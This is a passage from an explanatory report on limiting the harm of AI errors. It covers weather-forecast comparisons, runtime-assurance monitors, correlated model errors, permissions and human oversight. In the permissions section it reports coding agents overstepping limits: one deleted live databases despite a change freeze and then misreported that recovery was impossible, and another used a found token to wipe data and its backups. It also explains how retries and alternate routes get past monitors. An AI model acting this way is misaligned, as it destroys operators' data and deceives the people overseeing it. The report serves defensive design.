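The bias affects even an ideal forecast of the average. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 40°C and a standard deviation of 1°C, and the forecast is always exactly 40°C. On days hotter than 41°C, the average temperature is about 41.5°C, so the forecast looks 1.5°C too low. On days hotter than 42°C, it looks 2.4°C too low, so the shortfall grows with the margin. The AI models in this dispute are built to forecast the average because their developers trained them to minimise squared error. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, which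 can include extremes.

Zhang and colleagues knew of the dilemma, so they also selected cases in which both HRES and an AI model predicted a record. HRES still performed better. It also did so when they counted false alarms as well as misses.

Biegert and colleagues instead converted each of the same models' single-value forecasts into probabilities, using a statistical method that assumes only that a higher forecast means a higher expected outcome. They then scored the probabilities of extreme values on all days, including days without extremes. GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable and lead time they tested.

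This is compatible with the original finding, because the conversion removes systematic bias before scoring. The score measures how much information a forecast contains, which is closer to discrimination than to calibration. In parallel work on 2022, Biegert and colleagues attributed the change in rankings mainly to calibration, though HRES still did best at short lead times. Both sides may therefore be right. A deterministic AI forecast can rank hot days well while underestimating temperatures on the hottest, and anyone who uses its temperatures without correction will prepare for too little heat.

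#### Forecasts that give probabilities

The newer AI models produce ensembles, so researchers can test their probabilities directly. Dumé (2026) reported in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* that Zhang and his co-author Sebastian Engelke suspected these models would have similar limits and were testing them. Two papers by other groups have since contradicted that suspicion for heat.

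*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. At three days, the AI ensembles' Brier scores for heat records were 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's, while a standard statistical correction improved the physics-based ensemble's score by only 14%. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every run of the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

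Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles in the same year, up to ten days ahead, and included cold and wind extremes. They also moved the threshold beyond the old record, in steps scaled to how much the monthly extreme usually varies from year to year. The table compares the AI ensembles with the physics-based one, using a score that covers the chance and severity of an extreme.

| Forecast | At the old record | Two standard deviations beyond it |
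|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2 days ahead | All four 18% to 34% better | All four 55% to 62% better |
| Heat, 10 days ahead | All four 2% to 10% better | All four 26% to 46% better |
| Wind, 2 days ahead | Three 16% to 19% better, one 29% worse | Three better, one 37% worse |
| Wind, 10 days ahead | Three better, one worse | One better, three worse |

For heat, the AI advantage grows as events become more extreme, the opposite of what a soft cap would produce. But the last column includes only 28 cases of heat, some of them probably from the same heatwave. The comparison there also makes the AI models look better than they are, because the physics-based ensemble predicted such extreme heat about eight times too often.

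Much of the improvement comes from days when no record was broken. In two-day forecasts of whether temperatures would exceed the old heat record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain came from giving less probability to records that did not happen. Fewer false alarms are valuable, since people stop listening to a service that keeps warning of heatwaves that never come, but they do not show that the model gives better warning of real heatwaves. The results for cold are more reassuring, because all four AI ensembles also did better at forecasting the most extreme cold that occurred, two days ahead.

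#### What counts as the truth

The rankings also depend on the reference data. Not every grid cell has a thermometer, so researchers use either ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, or the starting conditions of the European Centre's own forecasts. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the starting conditions, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

Models tend to score best when measured against the data they were trained on. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen were last trained on the European Centre's starting conditions, and they clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when measured against those conditions. Against ERA5 their advantage shrank, and at three days the ensemble had the better Brier score for heat records. The choice of reference also matters in the older dispute over deterministic forecasts. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated that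 comparison for 2020, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES on temperature records measured against ERA5, but larger errors against the starting conditions. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference.

Weather stations provide a more independent check. Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 of them and found that WeatherNext 2 still improved the Brier score for heat records, by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days. However, about half of the station records were hotter than every run of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based one. A city should therefore not assume that a record will stand because no run exceeds it.

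On this evidence, a good AI ensemble is now the better choice for forecasting record heat, at least a few days ahead, but its wind forecasts still call for caution. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found a similar split for tropical cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, located storms better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 cyclones they could compare in 2025. But it underestimated peak winds in the earlier part of the forecast, when the physics-based ensemble was more accurate. An electricity company could take a storm's track from the AI ensemble and its peak wind from the physics-based one, and call in a human forecaster when their forecasts differ on whether its power lines will withstand the storm.

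## Limiting what an error can do

Deferral catches only the errors that an AI system makes with low confidence. If a bank's system approves a fraudulent transfer at 99.9% confidence, the transfer goes through. Operators therefore also need safeguards that limit the harm from undetected errors. Most of these safeguards also routinely prevent the system from doing things it would have done correctly.

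### Narrowing the ODD

The quickest safeguard is to stop using the system in the conditions where it fails. The operator can do this before repairing or even diagnosing the fault. Waymo did this twice in spring 2026, after its cars drove into construction zones on freeways. The dates come from Waymo's updated recall report, filed with NHTSA in July, which covers 3,871 vehicles.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
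|---|---|
| 11 April | A car in Phoenix drives past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone |
| 19 April | Five more such events happen in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee meets and restricts freeway driving until mitigations are in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into freeway lanes with active construction |
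| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, until it has found and addressed the root causes |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo starts installing new software |
| 25 June | Cars start to return to freeways |
| 29 June | All cars capable of driverless operation have the new software |

Waymo said its first mitigation included "improved awareness and response to freeway closures". That probably means better information about closures announced in advance, which would suit the Phoenix events, where cars drove up closed ramps into planned zones. In the Bay Area, the cars crossed a line of cones into a closed lane. Waymo attributed this to software that failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Information about closed ramps corrects neither fault. In the terms of ISO 21448, Waymo seems to have dealt with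 one triggering condition but not the functional insufficiency.

The June software addressed recognition and priorities directly. It also slows a car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone, which limits the damage if the car enters one despite those changes.

The second restriction kept Waymo's cars off freeways for about five weeks. This reduced service but was easy to enforce, because the cars' maps show which roads are freeways. The restriction after the flood recall was harder to enforce, because Waymo had to know in time where water would collect. An operator in a hurry should choose a boundary that the system can check reliably, even if it excludes many harmless situations.

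### A simpler controller that can take over

Some limits are too important to rely on the AI system to enforce. In *runtime assurance*, a monitor checks the system as it runs and hands control to a simpler controller when the system nears a limit. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to test new controllers on dangerous machinery. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *GURU* (2026), engineers have since applied the pattern to aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

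Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. Suppose an AI system flies the drone towards the boundary at 20 metres per second. The safe controller takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The distance it needs is

d = vt + v²/2a = 10 + 50 = 60 metres

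The monitor must therefore switch controllers 60 metres before the boundary, whatever the AI system was about to do. If engineers can prove only half that braking power in a strong wind, the distance grows to 110 metres, and the drone loses another 50 metres of airspace along every edge. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) makes the general point that the AI system's freedom depends on the size of the safe region engineers can certify for the backup.

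*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim of this approach as constraining the AI system's authority. The approach does not try to verify the system itself, so an operator could, in principle, replace the AI model without repeating the safety argument. This is a great advantage when developers release new models every few months.

The drone's monitor works because ordinary navigation equipment can supply the drone's position. A car's monitor also needs the positions of pedestrians, and that information usually comes from the same AI perception that steers the car. If the perception misses a pedestrian, the monitor will allow the car to drive at that person. Bloomfield and Rushby consider giving the monitor its own, cruder perception, which would treat everything on the road as an object to avoid. This should help, but it is hard to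 prove reliable and to operate without false alarms. They also suggest changing the task, for example by running a shuttle bus on its own track so that it does not need sophisticated perception.

Retries can also defeat a monitor. Suppose a bank's agent proposes refunds, and a checker wrongly accepts 5% of bad ones. If the agent responds to each rejection with a different bad proposal, and the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance that one of ten gets through is

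1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

After 50 attempts, the chance that the checker has approved at least one unsafe action is 92%. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, point out that this can happen without bad intent, because such AI systems normally try again after a rejection. They propose that the checker work out the whole set of permitted actions before it receives a proposal, and limit the chance that the set contains any unsafe action. That limit holds however many attempts the AI system makes, but only if the system can act solely through the checker.

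Wan and colleagues prove a further limit that no checker can escape. Let α be the risk of permitting an unsafe action, β the chance of refusing a safe one, and δ a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the available evidence distinguishes two situations that need different decisions. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1

If a dry underpass and a flooded one look identical to a car's sensors, δ is 0. A checker that lets the car into 95% of dry underpasses must also let it into at least 95% of flooded ones. Only better evidence, such as a reading from a water sensor, can improve both rates.

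Finally, monitors tend to check for immediate dangers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most work on the subject concerns collisions and road boundaries rather than whether the vehicle can still complete its journey. For example, a delivery drone could stay inside its airspace but no longer have enough charge to get home.

### Why stopping is not always safe

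When the monitor steps in, the system needs a fallback. For a train, halting is usually a good one, since signals keep other trains off the same stretch of track. An aircraft cannot halt in the air, and a car that halts may do so in a fast lane or in front of a fire engine. Bloomfield and Rushby cite dozens of incidents, reported by the city of San Francisco, in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. A shared cause can also stop many cars at once, as when Waymo's cars stalled during a power outage in the same city.

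Automatic emergency braking, the obvious simple backup for a driverless car, deals with only part of the danger. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a classification of human drivers' accidents with 37 categories, and tests in which such brakes helped prevent rear-end collisions but not sideways ones at intersections. A sensitive brake can also interfere with normal driving. If the main system recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the backup may detect only an obstruction and brake hard in traffic.

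Nuclear power stations limit the effects of errors with several layers of systems. An operational system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds without stopping it, and a shutdown system stops it if the limitation system fails. Engineers rely on the shutdown system for the safety guarantee. Shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, and the limitation system makes them rare.

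A bank could copy this design. If its payment system starts behaving oddly, the bank could go back to an older set of fixed rules and approve only small payments to familiar recipients. It would hold every payment only as a last resort, because blocking all payments for a day was the most costly event in its risk table.

A fallback must also be available when the system needs it. Wan and colleagues therefore count an action as safe only if the fallback remains available afterwards. A car whose fallback is to pull over should not enter a long tunnel with no hard shoulder while its sensors are failing. Similarly, if an AI agent stops after taking money from one account but before paying it into another, someone has lost the money, so its fallback should be to finish the transfer or undo it.

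### The arithmetic of redundancy

Another safeguard is to have a second system check the first. If each system fails on 1% of payments, and the failures are independent, both fail on the same payment with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01%. Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures have a shared cause, such as a new scam that both misjudge. That cause alone makes both systems fail on 0.1% of payments. Their other failures, 0.9% each, still coincide by chance:

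0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011

The joint failure rate is now about 0.11%, eleven times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so adding a third system with the same weakness would lower it only to 0.10%.

Identical copies of a program share all its design faults. *GURU* reports that in nuclear plants, such faults are the main concern about shared causes of failure in digital control systems, and that the established defence is to use different designs. For an operator that buys AI models, the natural equivalent is to use a checker from another company, but recent measurements suggest that this helps much less than one would hope.

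### How far the errors of AI models coincide

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies, so better models are not necessarily better at checking one another.

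Voting has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the vote often went to a plausible wrong answer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is really worth. With *k* judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number is

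k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

When nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was right only 91% of the time. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the truth, and those people disagreed on many items. This objection applies less to mathematics. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). The true rate is uncertain, because 17 is a small number and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared failure.

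Chen also found that correlations between pairs of models underestimate how often a whole group fails together. The correlations predicted a rate of about 2%, less than half of what Chen observed. Operators should therefore count joint failures directly on past cases with known answers.

For just two models, the correlation is enough. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both fail with probability

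p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

With error rates of 1% and a correlation of 0.1, the formula again gives 0.11%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used it in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to test whether a checker from another model family helps. They had 15 open-weight models judge true and false claims, and read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. The correlation fell from 0.36 within a family to 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an operator would do better to choose a checker for its accuracy than for its maker.

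Gorbett and colleagues also propose a simple test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The operator gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "this invoice matches the order" and "this invoice does not match the order". If both models accept both claims, they have certainly made the same error. The test misses cases where both models accept the wrong claim and reject the correct one, so passing it is only weak evidence that the models don't share errors.

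Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing cannot show that two systems fail independently enough to support strong guarantees, but that even an imperfect second check reduces how often the last line of defence has to act. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends backups that use a different kind of algorithm or sensor. For a bank, the best backup for an AI model is probably a simple rule, such as refusing any refund larger than the original purchase. The rule does not detect fraud, but it still limits the refund when a new scam fools the model, because the scam cannot change what the customer paid.

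### Teams of agents that check less

Operators increasingly split work among several AI agents, partly in the hope that the agents will catch one another's mistakes. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks and found reason to doubt this. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) then investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

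In the main experiment, agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions asked for software that catches at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Catching 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to decide which to sacrifice.

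In one version, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a manager agent divided the job among eight coding agents that used the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. An operator therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

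Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the work and were less likely to run the finished software on real data, so they found fewer of its failures and fixed fewer of those they found. Across all the models, the single agent's average advantage over the team was 24 points, which fell to 4 after controlling for whether any agent had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it. The evidence is weaker for the news task, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

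The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, then appoint one agent as safety lead, responsible for meeting the specification and able to change any file. A safety lead without a specification also helped, though less consistently. The specification, by contrast, made the agents more cautious but did not make them test more. Neither a group chat nor peer review reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

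All the models were from Anthropic's Claude family, and another Claude model judged what the agents had done from their transcripts. The scores also measure which goal the agents favoured, using the single agent's choice as the standard. A team can raise its safety score just by treating more patients, so the remedy does not necessarily make the software better at recognising sepsis. The remedy is easy to try, though, and an operator can check whether any agent in its team runs the finished product before delivering it.

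### Permissions and spending limits

An instruction is a weak way to restrict an agent because, as *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) states, "prompts are not enforceable constraints". Permissions are enforceable, since the agent's software cannot carry out an action that its login does not allow.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data, which he recovered himself. The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent could still change the live database. If its login had covered only a development copy, the same command would have destroyed nothing of value. The Stack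 reported that Replit's chief executive said the company was introducing this separation between development and live databases.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a similar accident happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the product, which PocketOS hosted with the cloud company Railway. The agent found a long-lived access token on a developer's machine and used it to delete the live database with a single API call. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the backups were on the same storage volume, so the call deleted those too. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway eventually recovered the data.

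A token that worked only in the test environment would have contained the error, and a backup in a separate account would have made it much less serious. Railway also had a safeguard that gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website. But Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, explained that the same request sent by software took effect immediately. This is the bypass that Wan and colleagues warn about, since a safeguard on one route does nothing if the agent can take another. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to software requests, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

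For an agent that handles money, the equivalent of a narrow login is a spending limit, and the limit has to cover the total. Suppose a bank allows its agent refunds of up to €200 each. If a fault makes the agent issue one every second for eight hours, the bank loses

28,800 × €200 = €5.76 million

A daily limit of €10,000 per agent caps the bank's loss from any one agent at €10,000 a day. The bank must also limit the total for all its agents, because 50 agents with €10,000 each could lose €500,000 a day. If the limits are tight, honest customers have to wait for a member of staff on busy days. Staff may then raise a limit to clear the queue and forget to lower it again.

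### Actions that can be undone

Some work requires broad permissions. An agent that tidies a database, for example, has to be able to remove records. The operator can still have the agent archive records instead of deleting them, save emails as drafts, or hold payments for an hour before they leave the bank. These measures slow service and use more storage, and the bank may have to keep a customer's data for a while after being asked to erase it.

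A period for undoing changes only helps if somebody discovers the mistake before it ends. A 48-hour window that opens on Friday evening closes on Sunday evening, possibly before anyone has been at work. Where possible, the operator should count the window in working hours, or have software compare the records before and after each large change and extend the window if too many have disappeared. Other actions can't be undone. If an agent sends a customer's medical history to a stranger, the bank can't reverse the disclosure, so an agent that reads such records should have no means of sending messages outside the bank.

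A backup offers little protection against an AI agent whose login can delete it, as PocketOS found. A backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete. Even a good backup returns the data only as they were when it was made, so a bank that backs up its records every midnight and loses them at 11 p.m. has to reconstruct 23 hours of payments from other sources.

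## Giving people the power and the time to override

Spending limits and backups work even when nobody is watching, but someone has to choose them in advance, and they cannot respond to a situation nobody expected, whereas a person sometimes can. *Human override* is a person's power to reject, correct or stop what an AI system does, together with the means to use it in time. Operators can easily give staff the power without the means. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because staff are responsible for preventing harm but have no real way to prevent it.

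### Three ways to involve a person

A person can approve each output, supervise the system and step in when necessary, or answer when the system asks for help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person who approves each decision as "in the loop" and one who supervises as "on the loop".

| Arrangement | Example | Where it suits | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
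| Approving each output | A bank employee signs off every large transfer | Few, expensive decisions that can wait | The employee approves out of habit |
| Supervising and stepping in | A safety driver sits behind the wheel of a test car | Work whose dangers are visible and develop slowly enough to stop | Attention drifts, and the person reacts too late |
| Answering on request | Remote staff advise a robotaxi that is unsure how to proceed | Large fleets whose cars rarely need help at the same moment | Confident errors never reach anyone, and requests can arrive all at once |

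The choice depends mostly on volume and time. A bank can hold a €50,000 transfer for an hour while an employee checks it. Checking 10,000 card payments a day, at a minute each, would occupy about 21 people full-time. Supervision needs fewer people, but it works only if harm develops slowly enough for someone to intervene. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, so a supervisor would have had almost no chance of stopping it.

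Operators usually need to combine oversight before, during and after an agent's work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent acted, by configuring what it could do and working out a plan with it. They also watched it run and reviewed the result. Reviewing code they had not written was hard, so some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

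### What an override needs

Suppose a fraud analyst is on duty at the bank at two in the morning and the AI system starts approving strange transfers. To stop them she needs five things:

- **Authority.** She can halt the transfers herself, without waking a manager.
- **Information.** Her screen shows the recipient's history and the reason for the approval, as well as a score.
- **Time.** The money has not left the bank yet.
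- **Skill.** She can recognise a scam without the system's help.
- **A manageable workload.** She does not have 400 other alerts to deal with first.

Gaube and colleagues add that people must be willing to override the AI, which depends on the organisation. If the bank pays its analysts by the number of alerts they clear, few of them will spend 20 minutes on one transfer.

An operator can check whether there is enough time to override by adding up the steps. Suppose a bank holds each transfer for 60 minutes. The alert appears after 20 minutes, and the analyst opens it 25 minutes later, investigates for 10 minutes, and takes another 10 to reach a manager who can stop the payment. That is 65 minutes, so the money has already gone. Letting the analyst stop the payment herself would cut the total to 55 minutes and save the money, while a better fraud model might make no difference.

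### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Even with enough time and authority, people show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Medicine has the best experiments on this, because researchers can give doctors wrong advice about invented patients without hurting anyone.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Experience reduced the effect, but the most experienced radiologists still fell from 82% to 46%.

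*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether wrong AI advice misleads doctors even after training. Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the gap on them was about 28 points.

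However, the gap probably overstates automation bias, because the comparison group also had AI advice, without planted errors. A doctor who ignored a wrong suggestion still lacked the help the other group received, and the trial cannot separate the effect of lacking that help from the effect of being misled.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) separates automation bias from errors that doctors would have made anyway. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis agreed with it 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they could not. They agreed even without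 seeing the suggestion because a case that misleads the AI often misleads a doctor too. The 17-point difference is therefore a better estimate of automation bias than the 55.8%, though in a study this small it could be due to chance.

The assistant also helped. Doctors had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations when they could see its suggestions and 62.3% when they could not. At least one author was affiliated with the assistant's maker, and the doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, so the comparison favors the assistant.

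How often would an AI system have to be wrong before its advice did more harm than good? *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, gives numbers for a rough answer. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. If *e* is the system's error rate and these effects stay constant, the two cancel out when

4.8e = 13.4(1 − e), so e = 0.74

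On average, then, even a mediocre system would help these readers, but averages can hide the most important cases. Students lost 9.6 points when the feedback was wrong, twice the loss for the whole group, and with AI feedback they became less accurate on X-rays that showed disease.

Warnings about particular cases may reduce the damage. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 doctors with AI training, all of whom could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Half of the cases contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating with a coloured traffic light, averaged from the judgements of three other AI models. Qazi and colleagues report that this group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

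A hospital should expect a smaller benefit in practice. The researchers had inserted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make them too. AI models do share many of the mistakes they make on their own, and the traffic light could well be green for those.

### People who oversee agents

Approving an agent's actions one at a time is the most familiar form of oversight and seems to be one of the weakest. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users would catch a dangerous one. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replace one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected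 it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

An automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People caught only six that the checker missed, so for this kind of error, requiring both to approve would have raised the total only slightly, to 943 (89.6%).

Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace most prompts with the checker. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. But low stakes alone do not easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were the same throughout. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

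Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't measure how many dangers they catch, since a user who rejects a plan may simply want something different. An operator would probably get more from its staff by asking them about a few substantial decisions than about hundreds of small ones.

Errors that look like success are harder to catch. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the visible checks but contained a hidden defect. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, yet fixed only 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

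The time participants spent on a task was a much better guide than their confidence to whether they had fixed the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time went on the repair, so a minimum review time would not necessarily help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

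Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

A better display does not necessarily make people's checks more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record people use to check a web-browsing agent so that it showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

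*Anchoring* makes this worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that people agree with a system more readily if they see its decision before forming their own. For a few high-value decisions, such as large transfers, the bank could have the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the system's. This takes longer and would be unworkable for 10,000 card payments.

### Overriding outputs that were right

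An overseer can also reject a correct output, and with an accurate system this quickly becomes the larger problem. Take the bank's 10,000 daily payments, of which the system misjudges 200. Suppose an overseer checks them all, catches 80% of the errors and wrongly overrides just 2% of the correct decisions. She fixes 160 errors and creates 196 new ones:

200 − 160 + 0.02 × 9,800 = 236

The bank now has more errors than before. To break even, she could override at most 1.6% of the correct decisions. If the system improved to 50 errors a day, the limit would drop to 0.4%.

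Deferral helps a great deal. If the system passes her only the 1,000 most doubtful payments, which contain 190 of the errors, she fixes 152 and creates about 16, leaving 64 errors in total. It also matters what each kind of mistake costs. If each error she fixes is a €500 fraud and each one she creates is a €5 delay, having her check every payment still saves €80,000 and costs €980 in delays, ignoring her salary.

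Experts sometimes rely on AI too little. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists followed correct advice more than wrong advice but mostly relied on their own judgement. In the *Clinicians' Trust* study itself, the participants, most of whom were nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations. An operator therefore cannot assume that its staff will rely on AI too much, or that they will rely on it too little, and a campaign to make them more sceptical could do harm.

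Researchers had seen both problems before AI agents were common. In 2019, Green and Chen asked people to make pretrial decisions with and without an algorithm's risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the score did not make the decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The AI may still have helped the people. If a doctor is right 80% of the time, an AI system 90% and the two together 87%, the pair does better than the doctor alone but worse than the system alone. In such a case, adding a person is justified only if the errors they catch would do more harm than the ones they introduce, or if someone must be able to take over when the system fails.

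### Does using AI erode the skill to override it?

A person who takes over from AI must be able to do the job, and relying on AI could weaken that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can highlight possible growths. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. They compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the centres introduced the software and 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

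The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall. But this was an observational study, and the patients differed between the two periods. Zhou points out that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which could greatly affect how much they found.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

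| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
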